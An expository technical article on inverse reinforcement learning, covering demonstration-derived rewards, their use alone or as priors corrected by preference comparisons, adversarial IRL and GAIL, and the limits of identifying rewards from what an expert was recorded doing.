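# Rewards learned from demonstrations: their use alone or as a prior in reinforcement learning, and their dependence on what was demonstrated

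## What is a reward learned from demonstrations, and in what sense can it be a prior?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number grading the result of each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function, which a person usually writes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with recordings of an expert doing the task and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, or nearly so. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal and offered three algorithms for finding one. Engineers have since trained robots on such rewards and used them to recommend driving routes. Some use the inferred reward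 alone, while others use it as a first guess that people then correct.

### A robot arm and a button

In one task from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, a robot arm must press a button. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to test rewards made of a first guess plus a learned correction.

The *state* is the agent's description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of 39 numbers, including the positions of the hand and the button and how far the gripper is open. An *action* is a small movement of the hand or gripper. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the *dynamics* of the environment determine which state follows. One attempt lasts 500 steps, and its sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*.

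The agent's aim is a high *return*, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define as the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step that has passed:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Cao and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Suppose the arm earns a reward of 1 when it presses the button and 0 at every other step. Pressing it at step 100 is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and pressing it at step 200 is worth only about 0.13, so an agent that maximises return will press the button as early as it can.

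That reward takes one line to write, but an arm moving at random hardly ever hits the button, and until it does every score is zero. Meta-World uses a more helpful reward. It gives up to 2 points per step depending on the gripper's opening and the hand's distance from the button, and once the hand is within 5 centimetres it adds up to 8 more as the button nears its pressed position. Somebody had to choose the 2, the 8, the 5 centimetres and the rate at which the reward falls off. The formula also needs the button's exact position, which is available in a simulator but often not in a real workshop.

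Plausible rewards can also be wrong. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, recall a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table but learned to slide the table, and a simulated car, rewarded for speed, that spun in circles. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a driver balances several aims at once and would struggle to write down how much each matters relative to the others, but can demonstrate how to drive.

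### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions produced by an expert, which may be a person or a trained agent. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that researchers often split demonstrations into separate state-action pairs. For the button task, Cao and colleagues recorded 50 attempts by a trained agent, which gave them 25,000 pairs.

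The simplest way to use the demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state, as one would train an image classifier. It needs no reward and no practice. But when the policy runs, a small error can put the robot's hand a centimetre to the left of any position in the recordings. The next prediction is then a little worse, and the hand drifts further into states the expert never visited. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. It is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. One remedy they describe, which works as long as the expert remains available, is to let the robot run, ask the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, and train again.

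Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits a reward function to the recordings and trains a policy to maximise it. Most algorithms alternate between the two, adjusting the reward to better explain the expert's behaviour and then the policy to earn more of the current reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial IRL (AIRL), which does this with a classifier that separates the expert's data from the agent's. IRL takes far more computation than behavioural cloning.

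People learn a reward from demonstrations because they hope it will carry over to new conditions. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help it choose a direction at one the expert never passed. A reward that favours high speed limits and few stop signs still applies on streets absent from the recordings. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the commercial version of the problem, in which drivers demonstrate on a closed test track but the car must work in traffic.

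Google Maps is the largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) could find for their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Its engineers inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. However, a new destination is only a mild change from the demonstrated conditions, because the road network stays the same.

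The hope is weaker for harder changes, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say only that a reward can transfer "in principle", because demonstrations under a single set of dynamics only partly determine it. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on travel behaviour, the reward has to capture a stable preference rather than one city's congestion or the quirks of its sensors. If the arm approached from the left in every recording, a reward for being on the left may fit the data about as well as a reward for pressing. Cloning does not avoid the problem either, and in an example from *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement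 Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a cloned policy behaves more or less meaninglessly in a new environment.

### What the recordings contain

How far a learned reward can be trusted depends on which states and actions the expert's demonstrations include, and how often. The *demonstration distribution* is the frequency of each state-action pair in the demonstrations. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) describes how to sample from a distribution of this kind by picking a trajectory at random, then picking one of its time steps uniformly at random.

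The frequencies reflect time spent, which may have little to do with importance. Suppose the expert reaches the button at step 60 and holds it down for the remaining 440 steps. Then 88 per cent of the data shows the button being held down, and 12 per cent shows the approach, which is the part a beginner has to learn. Some methods weight each step by the discount factor, which raises the approach's share to about 46 per cent when γ is 0.99.

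*Coverage* is the part of the state-action space that the demonstrations visit often enough to be useful. Theorists measure it relative to a policy of interest. The concentrability coefficient, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, compares how often the best policy visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the data. If the best policy spends 2 per cent of its time in a region that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, the ratio there is 20. The ratio is infinite if the region is missing from the data. Nobody can compute the coefficient exactly in practice, because the best policy is unknown.

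By this measure, a large set of recordings from an optimal expert is close to perfect as long as the environment stays the same, because the expert visits the same states as the best policy. But that coverage is not enough for a reward function. An agent that learns by trial and error starts by moving the arm behind the button, above it, and with the gripper at odd angles, and the reward has to score all of those states before the agent has any reason to leave them. Training therefore also requires coverage of the states a beginner reaches by mistake, and a good expert supplies almost no data on them.

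### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward can also come from a person's judgements of which of two pieces of behaviour is better, an approach called *preference-based reinforcement learning*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. The person may also call them equal or decline to compare them. A reward model then learns to predict the choices.

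The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring scores from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards over clip A, without discounting, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Cao and colleagues use clips of 50 steps. If the current reward model gives an average reward of 0.06 per step in clip A and 0.04 in clip B, the sums are 3 and 2, and the formula gives a probability of 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 0.73, that the person picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B, so a less expected choice changes the reward more.

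The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises both sums by 50 and leaves the prediction at 0.73, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward increases the difference from 1 to 2 and raises the prediction to 0.88.

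Learning a reward from comparisons is slow because one choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. Cao and colleagues allotted 5,000 comparisons to the button task, all answered by a script with access to the true reward. For a task with a window, which used five volunteers instead, they allotted 400. Palan and colleagues describe preference queries as "more accurate but less informative than demonstrations", which suggests using both.

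### The reward alone, or as a prior

An *imitation reward* is any reward function learned from demonstrations. It can be the only reward an agent has. The strict way to test this is to freeze the reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. The agent will then optimize for the reward's errors as much as for what it gets right, and no later information will correct them.

The alternative is to treat it as a *reward prior*: a reward available before other feedback arrives, which that feedback then corrects or supplements. The demonstrations show roughly what to do (go to the button, push), and the comparisons determine the rest. The motive is partly to save labels and partly that people do not always want what they demonstrate. Palan and colleagues cite research in which drivers wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did themselves. A car trained on an imitation reward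 alone would learn to drive as aggressively as they did, whereas later feedback could correct this if the reward were used as a prior.

How much room depends on what "prior" means, and the literature uses the word for three different constructions.

In Cao and colleagues' method the prior is a fixed term in a sum:

total reward = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

Here r⁰ is the frozen prior and r′ is the *residual reward*, a neural network that takes the state, the action and the prior's value as inputs. The comparisons train only r′. Suppose the prior gave the two earlier clips their sums of 3 and 2, and the person prefers B, the clip with the lower sum. The residual has to favour B by more than 1 point over 50 steps, or a little over 0.02 per step on average, before the total ranks B first. It can easily do so because Cao and colleagues let it range from −1 to 1 at each step. But if the prior's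 scores for two state-action pairs differed by more than 2, no amount of human feedback could reverse their order, so the method scales down priors with a large spread.

The word "prior" can also refer to a network's starting weights. In fine-tuning, one trains a reward network on demonstrations and then continues training it on comparisons between pairs of clips. Nothing in the second round keeps the network close to the reward it learned from demonstrations. An update for one pair can change the scores of states that appear in neither clip, so the original reward may be lost even where no comparison contradicted it. Cao and colleagues contrast their own method with fine-tuning.

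Statisticians mean something else again: a probability distribution, in this case over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to derive one from an expert's actions. Palan and colleagues build on that work. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for the button might be the distance of the hand and the depth of the button, so that a list of weights w specifies a reward function completely. Before any demonstration, all lists within a fixed size limit are equally probable. Afterwards the probability of w is proportional to

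exp(β × the total reward that w gives to the demonstrations)

where β expresses how competent one takes the demonstrator to be. At β = 0 the demonstrations change nothing; a large β concentrates the probability on weights that score them highly. Each comparison then reweights the candidates. If two of them were equally probable, and one had given the person's answer a chance of 0.73 and the other 0.27, the first is now 2.7 times as probable as the second. No candidate disappears, and the spread of the distribution shows how much is still undecided, which Palan and colleagues exploit to choose the next question.

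Palan and colleagues reweight candidate rewards and have no network to retrain under a new objective. Cao and colleagues class this method with those that pre-train a reward model and fine-tune it, which is right about the order in which the data arrives but misleading about how the method works. Problems with fine-tuned networks are therefore not evidence against keeping a distribution over candidate rewards.

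The fixed sum is more closely related to the distribution. Cao and colleagues derive it by assuming that the true reward is normally distributed around r⁰ with variance σ². The most probable reward, given the comparisons, then minimises the prediction penalty plus r′²/2σ², a term that penalises departures from the prior. In practice they drop this term and rely on the limits of −1 and 1. This approach keeps the peak of the distribution but discards its spread, and it uses the same σ for every state. An imitation reward is more reliable at the front of the button, where the recordings are dense, than behind it, where there are none, but the sum gives it the same weight in both places.

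## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning turn demonstrations into a reward?

AIRL connects rewards to behaviour through a probability model in which the expert usually, but not always, does what earns the most reward. The simplest assumption would be that the expert always acts optimally, but a reward of zero everywhere satisfies that assumption, and real recordings violate it because people hesitate and take detours.

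### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that model. In an environment where every action has one certain outcome, the probability that the expert follows a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(return of τ) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(return) over every trajectory the dynamics allow, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits the data, because it predicts that the expert acts at random.

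In the button task, a press earns 1, and the return is 0.37 for a press at step 100 and 0.13 for a press at step 200. Under the model, a particular trajectory with the earlier press is therefore only 1.26 times as probable as one with the later press. If a press earned 10, it would be about 10 times as probable. The size of an inferred reward therefore also reflects how consistently the expert chose the better option.

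The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. Many distributions over trajectories match an expert's averages, such as the miles of motorway and left turns per trip. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow and so adds no preference that the data do not require.

Fitting the reward means choosing the one that makes the recordings most probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each weight changes in proportion to the expert's average count of that feature minus the model's. If drivers make three left turns per trip and the current model predicts five, the weight on left turns falls, and it stops changing when the two numbers agree. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back from training, the model's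 most likely route matched 79 per cent of the distance driven, against 72 per cent for a rule that picked the fastest route.

Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. A model that assigns probabilities separately at each junction, as Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method does, gives the third route a probability of 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model scores whole routes, so it gives each a probability of one-third.

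The formula fails when chance affects the outcome. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a safe route to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Simply extended to such cases, the formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. A sufficiently impatient agent should then take the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return. Ziebart and colleagues later corrected this with maximum *causal* entropy, which counts randomness in the agent's choices but not in the world. AIRL can be derived from the corrected version, but many of its key results still hold only where outcomes are certain.

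### Replacing the sum with a classifier

This model is hard to use on a robot because Z is hard to compute. Ziebart and colleagues computed their probabilities from a complete map of the roads, but a robot arm's dynamics are often unknown. Even an arm with only ten possible movements per step has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible action sequences in a 500-step attempt.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way to avoid the sum. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces samples, and a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample is real. If real samples have density p and generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator outputs p / (p + q).

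In imitation, the generator is the agent's policy, and the program that picks the actions also computes their probabilities, so q is known. Finn and colleagues put this known value into the discriminator so that it learns only p, which they wrote in the maximum-entropy form exp(return) / Z. Training the discriminator then fits both the reward and Z. Finn and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to an existing sampling method for maximum-entropy IRL.

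Their discriminator judged whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, it overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal. AIRL judges single steps instead:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)]

D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. π(a|s) is the probability (or density, for continuous movements) with which the current agent chooses action a in state s. The function f, usually a neural network, is the only part that the discriminator has to learn. D is above one half wherever exp(f) exceeds π(a|s).

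### The training loop

AIRL starts with the expert's recordings, an untrained policy and an untrained f, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and store the trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to separate the expert's steps from the agent's. The loss is −log D on each expert step and −log(1 − D) on each agent step.
3. Give each of the agent's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D).
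4. Improve the policy on these rewards with any reinforcement learning algorithm, then return to step 1.

For step 4, Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. On most of their tasks, they collected 10,000 new steps of experience for each update.

The reward in step 3 looks arbitrary, but it simplifies. Since 1 − D equals π(a|s) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)], the two denominators cancel:

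log D − log(1 − D) = log [exp(f(s, a)) / π(a|s)] = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The term −log π(a|s) is large for actions the agent seldom takes, and its average over the agent's choices is the entropy of the policy. The agent therefore maximises the sum of f plus an entropy bonus. The maximum-entropy model describes the expert in the same way, with f as the reward. According to *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this maximisation amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from the agent's visits to the expert's.

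### A worked example with one state

Suppose there is one state with two actions, press and wait. The expert presses with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2, and the agent starts by choosing each action half the time. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for a press and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for a wait. The table shows how the values change as the agent learns, with the number for pressing first in each cell.

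| Agent's probabilities | Ideal D | Agent's reward, f − log π | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.615, 0.286 | 0.47, −0.92 | −0.22, −1.61 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | −0.22, −1.61 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.471, 0.667 | −0.12, 0.69 | −0.22, −1.61 |

The agent's reward corrects its current behaviour. At the start, pressing has the higher reward because the agent presses less often than the expert does. Once the agent matches the expert, both rewards are zero. If the agent overshoots and presses nine times in ten, waiting has the higher reward. Throughout, f stays at log 0.8 for pressing and log 0.2 for waiting.

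The choice of which quantity to save as the reward therefore matters a great deal. Saving f − log π at the end of perfect training would give a reward of zero for everything, and a new agent could learn nothing from it. After real training, the saved values would consist of the discriminator's remaining errors. Saving f − log π after an overshoot would be worse, because a new agent would learn to wait.

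Freezing f preserves the expert's preference. A new agent that maximises f plus the entropy bonus presses with probability 0.8, since exp(−0.22) is 0.8. Without the bonus, it presses every time. That may be an improvement if the expert waited by mistake, but not if it had a reason to wait.

With several states, f does change during training. The ideal discriminator then also uses how often each side visits a state, and solving for f gives

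f(s, a) = log(expert's probability of a in s) + log(expert's share of time in s / agent's share of time in s)

If "button held down" is treated as one state, the expert spends 88 per cent of the time there and a beginner 11 per cent. The second term therefore adds log 8, or about 2.1, to f in that state. This leads the beginner to hold the button down more, and the term shrinks to zero as the beginner's share of time there approaches the expert's. That leaves f equal to the logarithm of the expert's policy, the end point that Fu and colleagues derive.

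### GAIL, which learns a policy

The method most similar to AIRL is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced a year before AIRL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They asked why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should spend computation on learning a reward. GAIL runs nearly the same loop as AIRL, but its discriminator is an ordinary classifier without the agent's probability built in.

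In the one-state example, GAIL's ideal discriminator outputs the same numbers as AIRL's, ending at 0.5 for both actions. AIRL computes its output from two separate terms, exp(f) and π, so f can be extracted. GAIL provides only the output, which ends at 0.5 in every state and for every action, so Fu and colleagues call it unsuitable as a reward.

GAIL learned good policies for its time. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 per cent. GAIL needed about as much practice as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

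Ho and Ermon also saw a danger in matching the recorded frequencies of state-action pairs too exactly. Recordings are finite, so most pairs in a large environment never appear in them. An agent that matched the frequencies perfectly would avoid all of those pairs simply because they weren't recorded. GAIL matches the frequencies approximately, using a classifier that generalises between similar states, and AIRL depends on the same generalisation.

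### Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

Saving f avoids the blank reward but raises a different problem, because the expert's probabilities depend on the environment as well as on the goal. Write V(s) for the *value* of a state, which is the return, including the entropy bonus, that an optimal agent can expect from there. If outcomes are certain and the true reward r depends only on the state, then

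log(expert's probability of a in s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. Researchers call this quantity the *advantage* of the action. It mixes the reward with the change in prospects that the action brings about, and that change depends on where actions lead.

Ng, Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that mixtures of this kind cannot be detected from behaviour. *Potential-based reward shaping* takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. After discounting, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, so the terms cancel over a trajectory except for −Φ(s₀) and a vanishing last term. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the optimal policy stays the same. Without knowledge of the dynamics, no other kind of change guarantees the same optimal policy.

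Shaping can help a learner. For example, a potential that rises towards the button rewards the arm for each centimetre of approach, before the first press. But a shaped reward can produce the wrong behaviour when the dynamics change, as an example from Fu and colleagues shows. An agent in state S can take action a, which leads to state A, or action b, which leads to state B. From either it returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B, so the expert prefers a. A shaped version that gives 1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b and nothing afterwards produces the same behaviour. If the destinations are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with the true reward switches to b, but an agent with the shaped reward keeps choosing a and ends up in B every time.

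Rawat and Rust call the logarithm of the policy a "trivial" reward estimate because it fits the recorded behaviour perfectly whatever the true reward was. An f that has converged to this logarithm contains little more than a cloned policy does.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's full version therefore splits f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to capture the reward, and h the shaping. After training, one keeps g and discards h. This works only if training separates the reward from the shaping correctly. Fu and colleagues proved that it does under certain conditions, with g equal to the true reward plus a constant and h equal to the value function V plus a constant.

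The proof compares two expressions for f. Perfect training makes f equal the advantage, so

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

for every possible step. If one can separate the terms that depend on s from those that depend on s′, then h and V can differ only by a constant, and so can g and r.

This requires each action to have only one possible outcome. Otherwise f depends on which next state follows, but the expert's probability of choosing the action does not, so the two can agree only approximately. The true reward must also depend on the state alone. The one-state example violates that condition, and because g and h are the same for both actions there, the split version cannot express a preference for pressing over waiting.

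Separating the terms requires one more condition, *decomposability*. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. An environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

The three-state example fails this test. State S leads to both A and B, which links those two, but no state leads to both S and A, so even a state-only reward is ambiguous. With no discounting, adding 5 to the reward in S and subtracting 5 in A and B leaves the total for each round trip unchanged. Behaviour therefore stays the same, and no demonstration can reveal the difference. But if a new environment allows the agent to stay in S, it will stay there, collecting 5 points a step, and never visit A. The example would have passed the test if the agent had been able to stay put in each state during the demonstrations, because S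 would then have led to itself as well as to A and B.

Fu and colleagues tested whether AIRL recovers the true reward in a small environment with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transitions, where any action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant. When they let g depend on the action as well, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead. They also proved that only a state-only reward can remain correct under every possible change of dynamics.

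The leftover constant is harmless only if all attempts last equally long. If an attempt ends when the robot falls over, a positive constant rewards the robot for staying upright. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a case from Kostrikov and colleagues in which a simulated hopping robot learned seemingly competent behaviour from a fixed positive reward that stopped when the robot fell. An experimenter could mistake this behaviour for evidence of a well-learned reward, so the primer recommends comparing algorithms on attempts of fixed length, like those in the button task.

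Many real rewards depend on the action, for instance when a robot should use little energy. A change in g can then offset a change in h, so the split between them is no longer unique. Economists deal with a similar problem by fixing the reward of one option in advance. Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues (2026) did this when they applied AIRL to readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They set the reward for leaving to zero, and h to zero once a reader has left, which determines the reward for reading on. If these values are wrong, the learned reward still fits the behaviour perfectly but may predict badly under new conditions.

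### The 2017 benchmark

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL and with the whole-trajectory method on four simulated control tasks. Each algorithm received 50 demonstrations from an agent trained with TRPO on the true reward. The scores are average returns over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL, g may use the action | AIRL, state-only g | Whole-trajectory method |
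|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −261.5 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 460.6 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | −10.6 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1811.2 | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | −670.7 |

AIRL and GAIL performed similarly, each doing better on two tasks. This mattered in 2017 because many researchers expected that learning a reward, instead of imitating directly, would hurt performance. The method that classifies whole trajectories worked only on the pendulum, which supports classifying single steps.

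The table provides less evidence about the learned rewards, because its scores belong to policies that trained alongside the discriminator and received a fresh correction after every update. Fu and colleagues did not freeze a reward and train a new agent on it in this experiment, which they compare to "testing on the training set". The best AIRL scores also come from the version that the recovery theorem does not cover. The state-only version did worse on all four tasks, and on Half-Cheetah it scored less than half as much. So the evidence for good imitation and the proof that the reward can be recovered apply to different versions of the algorithm. Fu and colleagues tested the state-only reward separately, by training agents on it in altered environments.

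### Later challenges to the recovery result

Other groups later got poor results when they moved AIRL rewards to new environments. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) reports that these groups blamed either the decomposability condition, which they considered too idealised, or an unclear proof that training reaches the required equilibrium.

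Rawat and Rust report two results from 2021 that also set strict conditions on when behaviour determines a reward. Kim and colleagues proved that in small environments a maximum-entropy reward is strongly identifiable only if, among other things, the possible transitions are aperiodic, meaning that they do not force the agent through a fixed cycle. The three-state example violates this condition because the agent returns to S at every second step. Cao and colleagues (a different Cao from the one behind *Residual Reward Models*) proved that a reward can be identified up to a constant by observing the expert in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. An engineer with recordings from only one workshop lacks the second environment.

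Zhang and colleagues call decomposability overly restrictive and hard to verify. They replace it with a condition on the matrix P, which lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy. They argue that if P minus the identity matrix has a rank one below the number of states, a state-only g recovers the true reward up to a constant when the discount factor is close to 1. Since P is usually unknown, they draw its entries at random and use random matrix theory to show that the condition holds with a probability approaching 1 as the number of states grows. They confirm this pattern in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. They conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used with AIRL, not from AIRL itself.

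The three-state example contradicts the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. Its matrix has rank 2, as their condition requires, yet the reward with 5 added in S and subtracted elsewhere explains the expert equally well. A false state-only reward goes undetected only if its error has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and has the same value for every action available in a state. Decomposability relies on this severe restriction, but Zhang and colleagues average over the expert's actions before applying their condition. That leaves one equation per state, and every function Φ satisfies those equations for some error, so their condition cannot rule out the false rewards.

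Random matrices are also a poor model of a robot. They allow a jump from almost any state to almost any other, whereas an arm moves a few millimetres per step, so most entries of its matrix are zero. Zhang and colleagues consider obstacles, which add some zeros, but their simulations depart from the predicted pattern as the obstacles widen. The choice of algorithm may well affect transfer, but their argument does not rule out AIRL as a cause of poor transfer.

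All of these theorems assume that training reaches its ideal end point, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it often does not. Because the discriminator trains against the current agent, the reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier, less skilled agents, which makes the final version hard for a new agent to learn from. To reduce the problem, they kept trajectories from the previous 20 rounds among the agent's examples. The discriminator then also trains on some older mistakes, but after a long training run even those come from an agent that has already learned most of the task.

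## What can the learned reward say about states the expert never visited?

Even if AIRL's training reached its ideal end point, the demonstrations would not fully determine the reward. The expert's choice of one option implies only that the rejected options were no better.

A convention such as giving the worst state a reward of 0 and the best state 1 removes differences in scale or an added constant. But *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the same behaviour can also be optimal under two rewards that differ in more substantial ways, which can come from shaping or from states the expert never visits.

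### Three places to go

An expert starts in a state S and chooses between three others, G, L and M. Each is absorbing, which means that nobody who enters it can leave. S pays nothing, G pays 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so the value of G is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The expert goes to G in every recording. Suppose the learner has a complete map and knows the rewards in S and G, so that only the reward ℓ in L and the reward m in M are unknown. The values of L and M are 10ℓ and 10m. Going to G is optimal exactly when neither value exceeds 10, that is, when ℓ ≤ 1 and m ≤ 1.

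The *feasible reward set* is the set of all rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. Here it contains ℓ = 0.9 with m = −5, ℓ = −5 with m = 0.9, and every other pair in which neither number exceeds 1, so the demonstrations don't determine whether L or M has the higher reward. Recording the expert 5,000 times instead of 50 does not shrink the set, and longer recordings only add more steps in G.

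Often this does no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a unique reward is unnecessary if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome in the intended use. In the original environment, an agent will go to G under any reward in the set, apart from ties at exactly 1. But if something blocks G, the choice of reward matters. With ℓ = 0.9 and m = −5 the agent should go to L, and with the values swapped it should go to M. If it picks the wrong one, it loses 0.9 × 10 × 5.9, or about 53 units of return, which is nearly six times the expert's return from going to G.

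A network trained with AIRL would still output a number for L and another for M. The agent enters both while exploring, and the discriminator lowers f there because the expert never enters them. The more often the agent visits one of these states, the more examples the discriminator gets for lowering f there, until the agent stops visiting. The final numbers therefore depend on where the untrained policy tends to go and on how the network extrapolates from G, not on which of the two states the expert would prefer.

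### An expert who sometimes chooses differently

Real experts vary, and in the maximum-entropy model this variation is informative. Suppose the expert picks L with probability 0.001 and M with probability 0.0001. If each absorbing state allows only one action, so that the entropy bonus plays no part there, the model gives

0.9 × 10 × (ℓ − m) = log(0.001 / 0.0001) = 2.3

and ℓ exceeds m by 0.26. The same calculation against G gives ℓ = 0.23 and m = −0.02. Anyone who knew the expert's exact probabilities could therefore rank L above M.

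A dataset, however, records only how often the expert took each action. An action with probability 0.001 has a 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of never appearing in 50 independent choices, so most sets of 50 recordings would look exactly like those of an expert who always goes to G. Longer recordings do not help, because the expert chooses between G, L and M only once per recording. Fifty attempts of 500 steps contain 25,000 state-action pairs, as in the button task, but only 50 such choices.

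With 5,000 recordings, we would expect about five visits to L, and the chance of seeing none falls below 1 per cent. The chance of seeing no visits to M is still about 61 per cent. So a reward that is identifiable in principle can remain unknown even with thousands of recordings, and rewards are hardest to learn for the options the expert likes least.

The inference also depends on the noise model. If the expert sometimes enters L by mistake because L's door is next to G's, the frequency of those visits reflects where the door is, but maximum-entropy IRL would treat it as evidence that the expert prefers L to M.

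### Choosing one reward from the set

Someone who has to act after G closes still needs a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* classifies existing methods as best-case, worst-case or average-case.

Best-case methods train on any reward from the feasible set, which works well if that reward happens to be the true one. Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. Suppose ℓ and m can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Always going to L could then lose up to 18 units of return, while tossing a coin between L and M loses at most 9 on average. The coin toss limits the possible loss but makes no use of the recordings, which contain no information about the choice between L and M.

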